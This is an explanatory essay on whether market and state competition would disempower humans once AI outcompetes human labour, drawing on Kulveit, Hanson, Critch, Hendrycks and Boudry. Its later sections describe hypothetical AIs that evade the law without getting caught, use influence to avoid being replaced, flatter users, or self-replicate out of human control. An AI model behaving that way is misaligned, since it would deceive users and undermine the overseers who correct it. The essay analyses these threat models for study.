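# Would free competition between humans and AIs leave humans behind?

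## What the question asks and what "left behind" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do with their minds or, when it controls a robot, with their hands. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have long asked what would happen to people if AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. An employer who can buy the same work for less will usually do so, and one who refuses on principle will lose customers to one who does not. An army choosing its planners or an investor choosing a fund manager is in the same position. If AI is always the better buy and nothing restrains the buyers, it is hard to see why people would not lose. Yet some economists expect people to grow rich in that world. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "lose", which can mean several different things.

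### Free competition, capability and competitiveness

Free competition is rivalry for resources, customers or influence in which nobody can stop rivals from using whatever works best. Firms, states, political movements and species all compete in this way. Few real markets are fully free in this sense, because courts enforce contracts, regulators ban some products, and the police stop firms from burning down competitors' warehouses. Secure property is itself a limit on what rivals can do, so anyone who expects people to live off their savings in a world of AIs already assumes that somebody restrains the competition at least enough to protect property.

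In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind companies that hand over control. Competitive pressure is the loss an actor suffers by declining a practice that its rivals adopt. The company's managers and all their competitors may dislike the change.

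Capability is what an agent can do at any cost, and competitiveness is what it achieves for its cost. Suppose an AI can draft a contract as well as a lawyer, but uses $2,000 of computing to do it, while the lawyer charges $500. The AI is as capable as the lawyer, but nobody hires it because it costs more. If the price of computing halves every two years, as the economist Robin Hanson assumed in a numerical example in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the AI will cost the same as the lawyer after four years without becoming more capable. Hanson counts a computer as "better" if it does the same tasks more cheaply. An AI can also win customers while it is less capable than a person, if its work is only a little worse and much cheaper.

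*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses these words differently. It models humans and AIs as two parties dividing a stock of resources, and defines an AI's capability as its output per unit of resources, which is a measure of competitiveness. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI able to do almost all human work at least as well *and as cheaply* as people. A system that passed every professional examination but cost more to run than a professional would not qualify.

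### Five things people could lose

Someone who fears that humans will be left behind may mean that they will lose wages, share of wealth, living standard, control or survival. Wages are what people earn by working. Their share of wealth is the fraction of everything owned that belongs to them, and their living standard is what they can eat, use and enjoy. Control is the power to decide what happens to themselves and to the world around them. Survival is a matter of degree.

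A person can be left behind in one of these five meanings and not in others. A retired shareholder earns no wage and may live better than she did when she worked. Hanson thinks that all of humanity could end up in her position. In his model, wages may fall below what a human needs to live on if machines need less. Even then, income per human rises rapidly, provided that humans keep a constant fraction of the capital. Bryan Caplan, another economist, summed this up in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who expected ever greater abundance, and Thomas Malthus argued that population growth drives living standards down to subsistence. On this view, people who own things enjoy the abundance, while the machines, which have only their work to sell, earn just enough to subsist.

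The opposite case is a well-kept ward, such as a child with a large inheritance and a conscientious guardian. She is comfortable but decides nothing. Some people think this kind of relation is the best available outcome. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) reports a keynote talk in which Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, and that people should therefore aim for healthy unequal relations like the one between parent and child. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that children grow up and that a human ward can appeal to the courts if her guardian turns bad. A ward who could do neither would stay comfortable only as long as her guardian wanted her to.

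Mohseni's examples from biology and farming are harsher. A domesticated animal survives on terms its keeper sets. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Horses survived as a species, and many alive today may be better fed than plough horses were. Humans could likewise become a small, contented population, and people would disagree about whether to call that survival or the loss of nearly everyone who might have lived.

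People can also have control without comfort, as the citizens of a poor democracy do. But the five losses are linked, and extinction would bring the other four. Most people now depend on wages for their living standard. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60%, roughly stable for over a century, and if people lost their wages, that income would have to come from somewhere else. People who keep control can protect the rest, since they can vote themselves a pension or refuse a bad bargain.

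Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish two forms of what they call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues consider the relative form harmful too, because even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources toward goals it chooses.

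A loss also has to be measured against some baseline. Mohseni uses how well off people were before AI, and points out that bargaining may leave them with less, because it guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the stronger side can make failure very bad for the weaker one, the two may reach a peaceful and efficient agreement that leaves the weaker side worse off than if they had never met. Mohseni does not claim that the world before AI is the right baseline, and allows that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently. That seems right, since a person whose income doubles while AIs take almost all of an enormous new surplus is better off than before but may have a complaint about fairness.

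Whether humans are left behind also depends on which humans one means. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group that controls something the AIs cannot get elsewhere stays above its old position until the AIs hardly need anyone. The rest of the population comes to depend on the AIs' concern for it much earlier. So "humans still own half of everything" could be true even if only a few thousand people owned that half.

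### Share against level

The difference between share of wealth and living standard is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that humans hold 99% of all wealth and that their holding grows at 3% a year, while AIs hold 1% and theirs grows at 10%, both continuously compounded. Write *H* for the human holding, *A* for that of the AIs, and *g* for a growth rate. After *t* years the ratio of the two is

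$$\frac{A(t)}{H(t)}=\frac{A_0}{H_0}\,e^{(g_A-g_H)t}=\frac{1}{99}\,e^{0.07t}.$$

The holdings are equal when this ratio reaches 1, at *t* = ln 99 / 0.07, or about 66 years. By then human wealth has multiplied by *e* to the power 0.03 × 66, a little over seven.

| Years from the start | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 75% | 4.5 |
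| 66 | 49% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 8% | 20 |
| 131 | 1% | 51 |

So a people could lose almost its entire share of the world's wealth and still end up fifty times richer. A head start helps little, because the starting ratio enters the formula only through its logarithm. If the AIs began with a tenth as much, they would need just 33 more years to catch up. The decline is also hard to see at first. Humans still hold three quarters of the wealth after 50 years, but once their share reaches about half, it falls to 8% in another 34 years.

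The right-hand column gives total wealth, not wealth per person. If the human population grew by 1% a year, wealth per person would have risen less than fourfold by the time the shares were equal. A more serious problem is that the column doesn't show what the money can buy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AIs may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive while most other things become cheaper. People with seven times as much wealth might then still be unable to afford a house. Humans' share of wealth therefore affects how well off they are in absolute terms, because a bidder's chance of getting something scarce depends on how much they have compared with the other bidders.

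Mohseni models how far a small share of resources can stretch. In the form that Mohseni uses for computations, human well-being is 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the human share of resources and *s* is the productivity of those resources for humans, which AI raises. Before AI, humans have everything (*x* = 1) and *s* = 1. To be equally well off afterwards, they need *sx* = 1, or a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, they need only a tenth of the resources. However, Mohseni warns that technology reduces the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point, so *s* presumably cannot rise for ever for necessities.

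The slower growth of human wealth is an assumption in the calculation. If people could invest in the same ventures as the AIs, at the same return, both holdings would grow at 10% and each group's share of total wealth would stay the same. Whether people could do this is one of the main points in dispute.

### Labour, values and the things valued

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. In ordinary working life, one person usually fills all three roles, since people work for their own ends and largely for their own benefit. AI might separate these roles for nearly everybody.

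Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive for almost every purpose as technology matures, and he is dismissive of the idea that people will always want human priests and poets. He thinks that keeping human work important to the economy in the long run would require massive constraints on competition. But human *values* would not necessarily lose, because AIs could earn, build and fight on instructions that express what people care about.

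The five losses fit this distinction fairly well. Wages are the price of labour. Control and share of wealth go with the values that direct labour, since they determine whose purposes it serves. Living standard and survival concern people as things that somebody values. The retired shareholder no longer works but still directs labour. The ward does neither and depends on being valued by someone else, which is a much weaker position.

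Carlsmith himself finds the picture odd. It assumes that human values can be transferred to machines intact, but people often learn what they want by doing things for themselves. Even if the transfer works, AIs whose values take more resources to pursue might lose to AIs whose values take fewer. For example, an AI that must keep frail human bodies alive has to spend resources that its rival may not.

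### Where the question comes from

Hanson traces the economic side of the question to 1821, when David Ricardo recognised what machines that substitute directly for labour might do to wages. In Hanson's own modern version, a 2001 model, wages collapse but human income may rise. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether evolution among future minds might eliminate the things that make life worth living, possibly including consciousness. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, that people can gain influence as effectively as any rival by having AIs copy the rival's methods. The computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues held the first workshop on the subject on 14 July 2025. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he said he hoped it would make more people realise that there was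 "basically no plan or positive vision". *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that the best plan to come up was to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced a second meeting for December 2025 in San Diego, with a talk by Beren Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the call for the third meeting, in Berkeley in May 2026, asks whether any stable arrangement preserves "non-competitive human values".

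### Six answers

People who doubt that free competition must leave humans behind, or that it would matter if it did, give six main answers, each denying something different.

1. AI will stall, or people will enhance themselves and keep up, which denies that AIs will open a lasting lead in competitiveness.
2. Human work will keep its price even when AIs are better at it, so that being outperformed need not mean losing one's wage.
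3. Humans will live off what they own; this grants that wages may vanish and denies that living standards must go with them.
4. AIs will compete on humans' behalf, in which case the contest is not one of AIs against people at all.
5. Governments, or agreements among the rivals, will restrain competition, which denies that it will stay free.
6. Replacement by AIs is acceptable, an answer that concedes the losses, possibly survival too, and denies that they would be bad.

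## The argument that free competition leaves humans behind

The argument that people would lose has five premises.

1. AIs come to do nearly all work better than people for what it costs.
2. Firms, states and other groups that replace people with AIs outperform those that do not.
3. Groups that decline to replace people shrink, or give in and follow the others.
4. Institutions have served people largely because they needed people.
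5. Once institutions stop needing people, nothing else protects them.

The first three explain why replacement would spread, and the last two explain why it would hurt people. If all five are true, people first lose their wages because employers stop hiring them. They lose control as governments and companies stop depending on them. Their share of wealth, living standard and survival then depend on the goodwill of whoever or whatever is in charge.

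### Why replacing people would pay

People have often predicted that machines would end human work, and so far they have been wrong. Anyone who holds the first premise therefore needs a reason to think AI is different. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. A calculator does sums, for example, but a person still has to know which sums to do. If an AI can work that out too, people have fewer tasks to move to.

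AIs also have cost advantages. A human expert needs years of training, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI and run it day and night. The law adds to these advantages, because employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages and provide safe conditions for people, but have almost no comparable obligations for software. If a worker earns $100 a day and employing her adds $30 in charges, an AI that costs $120 a day will replace her, even though her wage is lower. Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations alone can weaken people's position. Students do not train for professions they think AI will take over, and firms stop teaching skills they expect to buy as software, so human workers become less skilled as AIs improve.

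The first premise is false if AI stops improving while it still does many kinds of work badly or expensively, or if people improve as fast as AIs do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, says they all assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted.

The behaviour of states gives the second premise some support. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states compete out of insecurity, even without wishing to dominate, because no central authority will rescue them if a rival grows stronger. If automated labour becomes a source of economic strength, they can hardly ignore it. *Technological Change and the International System* concludes that over the past two hundred years, states adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated. This is good evidence that rivals adopt what works, but it is weaker evidence that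 replacing people will work, because most of those technologies made workers more productive.

Free competition might not leave humans behind. A company that keeps people could win if customers insist on dealing with people, or if people and AIs together do better than AIs alone. The advantage of combining them may not last, though. In chess, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone for some years after computers beat the best players, but then the person stopped adding much. The second premise also doesn't by itself mean that everybody loses their job, since comparative advantage might leave people with the work at which they are least outclassed.

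### What happens to those who decline

The rise of farming is the best historical test of the third premise. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* counts it among the most important changes in history that competitive pressure caused and nobody chose. The skeletons of early farmers are often shorter than those of earlier foragers, with worse teeth and more signs of hunger and infection. Yet farmers took over most of the world's good land, while foragers remained mainly in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic, where crops grow badly.

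A way of life can spread while making people less healthy. Suppose a valley that feeds 50 foragers could feed 1,000 farmers, and each generation of farmers is 10% larger than the last. Fifty farmers would become 1,000 in ln 20 / ln 1.1, or about 31 generations, which is roughly 800 years. People might not notice much change in their lifetimes. But the farmers would eventually outnumber a neighbouring band of 50 foragers by twenty to one, and could take its valley even if each farmer were smaller and sicker. The band cannot protect its way of life just by refusing to farm, because its neighbours can still farm and outnumber it. The farmers cannot return to foraging either, because it would feed only one in twenty of them.

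Archaeologists disagree about how often farmers drove foragers out and how often foragers took up farming themselves. This makes little difference to the third premise, because foragers who declined to farm either dwindled or gave in. The comparison with AI is weaker because the farmers who won were human, they still needed one another's work, and their descendants eventually became far richer than any forager. Farming shows that competition can impose a change that makes people worse off for a very long time, but not what happens when the winners have no use for people.

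Some abstainers do survive. The Amish decline much modern technology and their numbers are growing quickly, but a state protects their farms and nobody powerful badly wants what they have. The third premise would fail for everyone if rivals could stop one another from adopting the practice. Assadi finds it hard to see how they could without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders.

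### Why institutions have served people

So far the argument explains why people might lose their jobs, but it needs its fourth premise to explain why they would lose anything else. Kulveit and colleagues say people keep large institutions working for them both by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy, and by being needed. They suspect that being needed may matter more, and that its importance is hard to see because institutions have always needed people.

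Companies need people both as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she does useful work herself. If AIs do the work, workers stop earning money, and producers lose their reason to make what workers want. Strikes and boycotts also become less powerful, because an employer can replace strikers with AIs and few companies fear a boycott by people with nothing to spend.

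Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues think rulers granted mass schooling and broad political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed two generations later. They contrast these with rentier states, which get their income from oil or a similar source. Such a state has less need to tax its citizens and therefore to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in much the same position. It might also have automated police. If they obeyed reliably, it would not have to worry, as even dictators have,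 that its forces would refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die with them, or to decline when their community loses to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit, because AIs that write, recommend and converse can spread an idea even if it harms or kills the people who believe it. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and later models from other companies would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. The example is also weaker than that of the oil states, since people made Sydney famous because they found it entertaining.

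Luke Drago, a writer on AI and the economy, argued on the Limitless Podcast that states and companies have an incentive to care about everyone while everyone can contribute economically, and that this incentive would weaken if AI replaced everyone's labour.

Institutions have often treated the people they needed atrociously, so being needed cannot be enough to protect people. A commenter on *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* raises slavery, indentured servitude and the violence that Ford used against union organisers. People seem to do well when others need their cooperation *and* cannot easily force it out of them. This correction makes the outlook worse in one respect, because AI could make force easier to use while also making human cooperation unnecessary. But it also gives some reason for hope. If slaves were needed all along, something besides need, such as moral conviction, law or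 organised resistance, must have helped to free them, and these could in principle outlast the need for human work.

Rich democracies also pay pensions to people who will never work again and support people who have never been able to work. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remains one with a generous welfare state. But pensioners vote, younger workers expect to need pensions themselves, and Norway still needs most of its citizens to work. Every society that has treated people it did not need well has still needed most of its people, so there is no clear historical evidence of what happens when a society needs almost none of them.

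### Competition between states

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, have studied how competition can make states treat their own citizens worse. At the July 2025 workshop, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, MacInnes argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce their citizens' protections, and drew parallels with past episodes. *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly, also concerns competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states. "Anarchy" here means that no government is above the states.

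Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded the steps of the talk's argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions over time, and a technology that looks harmless can lower well-being by giving an advantage to institutions that limit it. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong", which is understandable because each step is close to a truism. The effect on well-being depends on which kind of institution a given technology favours, and that can change.

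A standard equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread, makes this precise. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the share of world power that belongs to states with institutions of type *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* the rate at which their power grows, and *w<sub>i</sub>* the welfare of their citizens. Each type gains share if its power grows faster than the average:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(p_i-\bar p).$$

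If welfare within each type stays fixed, average welfare, weighted by power, changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt}=\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,(p_i-\bar p)=\operatorname{Cov}(p,w).$$

Competition raises average welfare when the states that treat people well also grow faster, and lowers it when they grow more slowly. Suppose protective states have a welfare of 10 and harsh states have a welfare of 4. Each group starts with half of world power, and the harsh states grow one percentage point a year faster. After 100 years, the protective states hold 27% of world power and average welfare has fallen from 7 to 5.6. After 300 years, they hold 5%. Average welfare would fall faster if protective states also copied the harsh ones.

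In the age of factories and mass armies the covariance was plausibly positive, since healthy, literate citizens worked and fought better. This is Tilly's argument in another form, and it explains how competition could have been good for people until now and turn bad later. A technology can also lower the covariance. The cotton gin made cotton much cheaper to clean, which made slave plantations more profitable, and slavery spread across the American South. But an institution that succeeds in one market can still lose a larger contest, as slavery did when the free-labour North outproduced the South and defeated it in war.

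Two other studies give reason to doubt that ending competition would protect people. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, model societies that evolve through conflict, in which more powerful states have the advantage. When outsiders have little influence, one state tends to dominate. In a simple example, that state taxes too heavily, pays its officials well and leaves its people with low welfare, so people might be no better off under a single winner than among rivals. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether outside competition drives rulers to extract more from their people, arguing that leaders maximise their resources whatever their neighbours do. If that is right, a ruler who no longer needed his people might neglect them even without pressure from a rival.

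*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the next talk, by Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, as a direct rebuttal. Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. In an equilibrium, no one can gain by changing only their own choices.

A simpler repeated game, which is not Patell's model, shows one way this could work. Each year two states choose whether to keep their citizens' protections or strip them to gain strength. If both keep them, each gets 3. If one strips and the other keeps, the stripper gets 5 and the other 0. If both strip, each gets 1. Suppose that each state keeps its protections until the other strips, and strips for ever afterwards. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping is then at least as good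 as stripping if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when δ is at least ½. Two states that care enough about the future can compete for ever without either giving up its protections.

The result is fragile, however. Stripping by both sides is also an equilibrium, and nothing in the game ensures that the states reach the better one. Deterrence requires that the victim can retaliate. If one year of stripping let a state overpower its rival for good, it would get 5 every year without being punished. The bargain is harder to sustain among more states. If each state has a 95% chance of keeping its side and a single defection ends the bargain, it holds with probability 90% between two states and 36% among twenty. Patell's claim is a counterexample to the view that competition *must* erode welfare, but it is less reassuring about an industry with hundreds of firms,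 or about a technology that might give one side a decisive lead.

### How each defence weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones. The state can step in if the economy stops serving people, and public opinion can correct the state if it goes wrong. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to win favourable laws and attitudes, and companies that gain from automation could likewise spend part of the gain on winning support for more of it.

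Even well-meant fixes can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, living standards are safe for the moment, but citizens lose the leverage they had when the government relied on their taxes, and the government can now withhold their income. If it also polices AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help against an overbearing government, but it would also make swaying voters more rewarding, and AIs may be very good at that. Revolution has been the last resort, but a state with sufficiently advanced surveillance could break up an uprising before it began.

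This part of the case is the most original and has the least evidence. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Kulveit and colleagues wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical support, of the kind that the oil states provide. The criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues show how each defence *could* fail but don't estimate how fast, and a voter who starts receiving state payments does not immediately become powerless. If these influences are indifferent to human values, as they claim, the same influences can also help humans, because people who still control the state can use it to secure their economic position. Much therefore depends on whether people act while they still have the votes, the money and the soldiers on their side.

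### Why the argument needs no hostile AI

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence through ordinary motives alone, even while each AI follows its instructions. Companies lobby against regulation to protect their profits, states invest in AI to avoid falling behind, and lonely people defend their relationships with chatbots. The argument so far doesn't require an AI that hates people or plots against them. Competition might also select for AIs that disregard humans, which would make things worse, but the argument doesn't rely on this either.

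In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story in which competition leaves humans behind. Software companies sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it close deals faster, and the others begin to fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with one another, and robots take over the physical work. Human employees leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring an antitrust case, because the legal test is whether consumers are harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies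 gradually use up resources that people need but machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators keep up for longer, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries follow them or lose importance. The ending is the same each time, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold one member back. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one AI company might achieve little, because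 competitive pressure would bring another to the same place. Critch would therefore reduce the pressure itself, and also make sure that the AIs and their owners care about human survival.

It is less clear that the story works without badly designed AI. The companies in Critch's story roughly maximise production, but their real objectives are opaque numbers left over from training, which nobody chose. If each company instead had an AI that faithfully served its shareholders, the shareholders could automate everything, trade at full speed and still stop before using up the air they breathe. One reply is that faithful AIs serving different people could still ruin a shared resource, as fishing fleets can empty a sea even though every captain wants fish next year. That reply works for air and water, because no owner can protect their own portion, but it works less well for a shareholder's income,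 which a faithful AI would have every reason to protect. The story therefore more strongly supports the claim that the outcome could happen without anyone intending it than the claim that it would happen even with aligned AIs.

### Whether people would lose inevitably

The fifth premise is much stronger than the other four. The argument only needs those four to be true on the whole, but the fifth says that *nothing* else protects people, so a single protection that works and lasts is enough to refute it. That protection might be property law, a treaty between governments, or AIs that care what happens to people. The organisers of the 2025 workshop had no real plan to offer, but their *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* adds that it is "not obvious we're doomed". The lack of a plan does not prove that no protection exists, since modern welfare states also grew up piecemeal without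 a full plan.

The fifth premise is harder to dismiss over long periods, because a protection has to keep working. If a protection has a 1% chance of failing permanently each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. If the risk stayed constant, "inevitably" would be a fair word for the long run, even though people might live well for generations first. But the risk could fall over time, for example if early success makes an arrangement more secure. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% of its current value each year, the yearly risks add up to only about one half, however long one waits, and the protection has about a 60% chance of lasting forever.

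The first four premises therefore support the claim that people strongly tend to lose wages and control under free competition, and the other three losses may follow. Proving that people *must* lose would require showing that every possible protection is either missing from the start or certain to fail eventually.

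## Whether competition would select for AIs that disregard humans

The economic argument can hold even if every AI faithfully serves its owner. A stronger argument is that competition would also change what AIs are like. If AIs that care about people are outcompeted by AIs that do not, people cannot count on the goodwill of AIs once institutions stop needing human work. They could then lose control and their lives as well as their wages. The best-known version of this argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023).

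### The conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population differ from one another (variation), later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance), and some variants spread faster than others (differential success). These conditions don't require genes or even living things.

Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AIs and will adapt them to different jobs. Developers make new models by modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Customers adopt some AIs and drop others, and rivals copy the successful ones. Web browsers have already evolved this way. Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on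 the same technology as Chrome.

Meeting the conditions doesn't settle *which* traits spread. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because nothing in it refers to biology, makes this clear. Give each AI a score *z* for how far it disregards people, and let *w* be the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. A bar marks an average and Δ a change from one generation to the next. Then

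$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance term is the effect of selection, as it was for competing states. The other term covers changes made during copying, such as retraining. Suppose that 50 AIs out of 100 disregard people. If they average 1.2 copies each and the rest average one, their share rises to 55%. If customers dislike them and they average only half a copy each, their share falls to 33%. If they average 1.2 copies each but developers successfully retrain a quarter of those copies, their share falls to 41%. So Hendrycks also needs to show that disregard for people helps an AI spread, and by enough to outweigh whatever developers do about it.

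### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection usually produces selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother can then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and so avoid feeding their young. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

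He thinks similar traits would help AIs. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The AI with the weaker rule has more options and will sometimes win business that the other must refuse. An AI that gains influence over budgets and staff can use that influence to avoid being replaced. An AI that tells users what they want to hear may be more popular than one that tells them the truth. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because other developers can build less scrupulous AIs. If this selection went far enough, it might produce what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, the desire for growth and resources for their own sake.

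Hendrycks also sees a trend in the history of AI toward systems that people understand less. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and nobody could learn its strategy by reading its code. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not foreseen. Developers accepted each loss of transparency because the new methods performed better. This is good evidence that competition can reduce people's understanding of AIs, but it is not evidence of selfishness, since AlphaZero was no less obedient than Deep Blue.

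The animal examples have a more serious weakness, which is that nobody decides which lions get to breed.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply in the journal Philosophical Studies, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, the traits change by small accidents, and nobody plans the result. They argue that AI development is less Darwinian because developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once and have some understanding of what their changes will do. Most importantly, people decide which AIs to release and which to discard.

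Dogs are domesticated, which biologists usually take to mean that people control their reproduction. For thousands of years, people have killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as well as lions do. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they point out that whether the result is selfish depends on which kind of selection produced it.

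They claim only that the traits of a domesticated population depend on what the breeders want, not that domesticated AIs would be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AIs to kill.

Competition might still force the breeders to select traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Regulators set standards, and airlines with bad records lost customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. The example shows that competition doesn't always erode safety. But everyone hears about a plane crash, and the victims include the airline's customers, whereas harm done by an AI may go unnoticed or fall only on people who aren't customers.

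Boudry and Friederich concede that selfish and domineering AIs should be expected if AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They call this process "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own, and say it would put human societies in grave danger. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Hendrycks's argument would not apply to those AIs, but people would benefit only if the AIs planned for a future that included them.

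### The exchange over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warn of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, was a small ecosystem of this kind. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them.

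Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of AI programming agents and tests the new versions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that an agent's chance of leaving descendants depends mostly on its score in coding tests that people chose. That seems right, and it makes the system a fast breeding programme rather than an ecosystem. PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a letter, with a reply from Müller and colleagues.

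Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AIs would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AIs that replicate themselves. They disagree about whether people still control reproduction when anyone can download a model, alter it and pass it on. Müller and colleagues compare this to ecology because no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type. But under competitive pressure, a thousand companies with different tastes may all keep whichever AI makes the most money.

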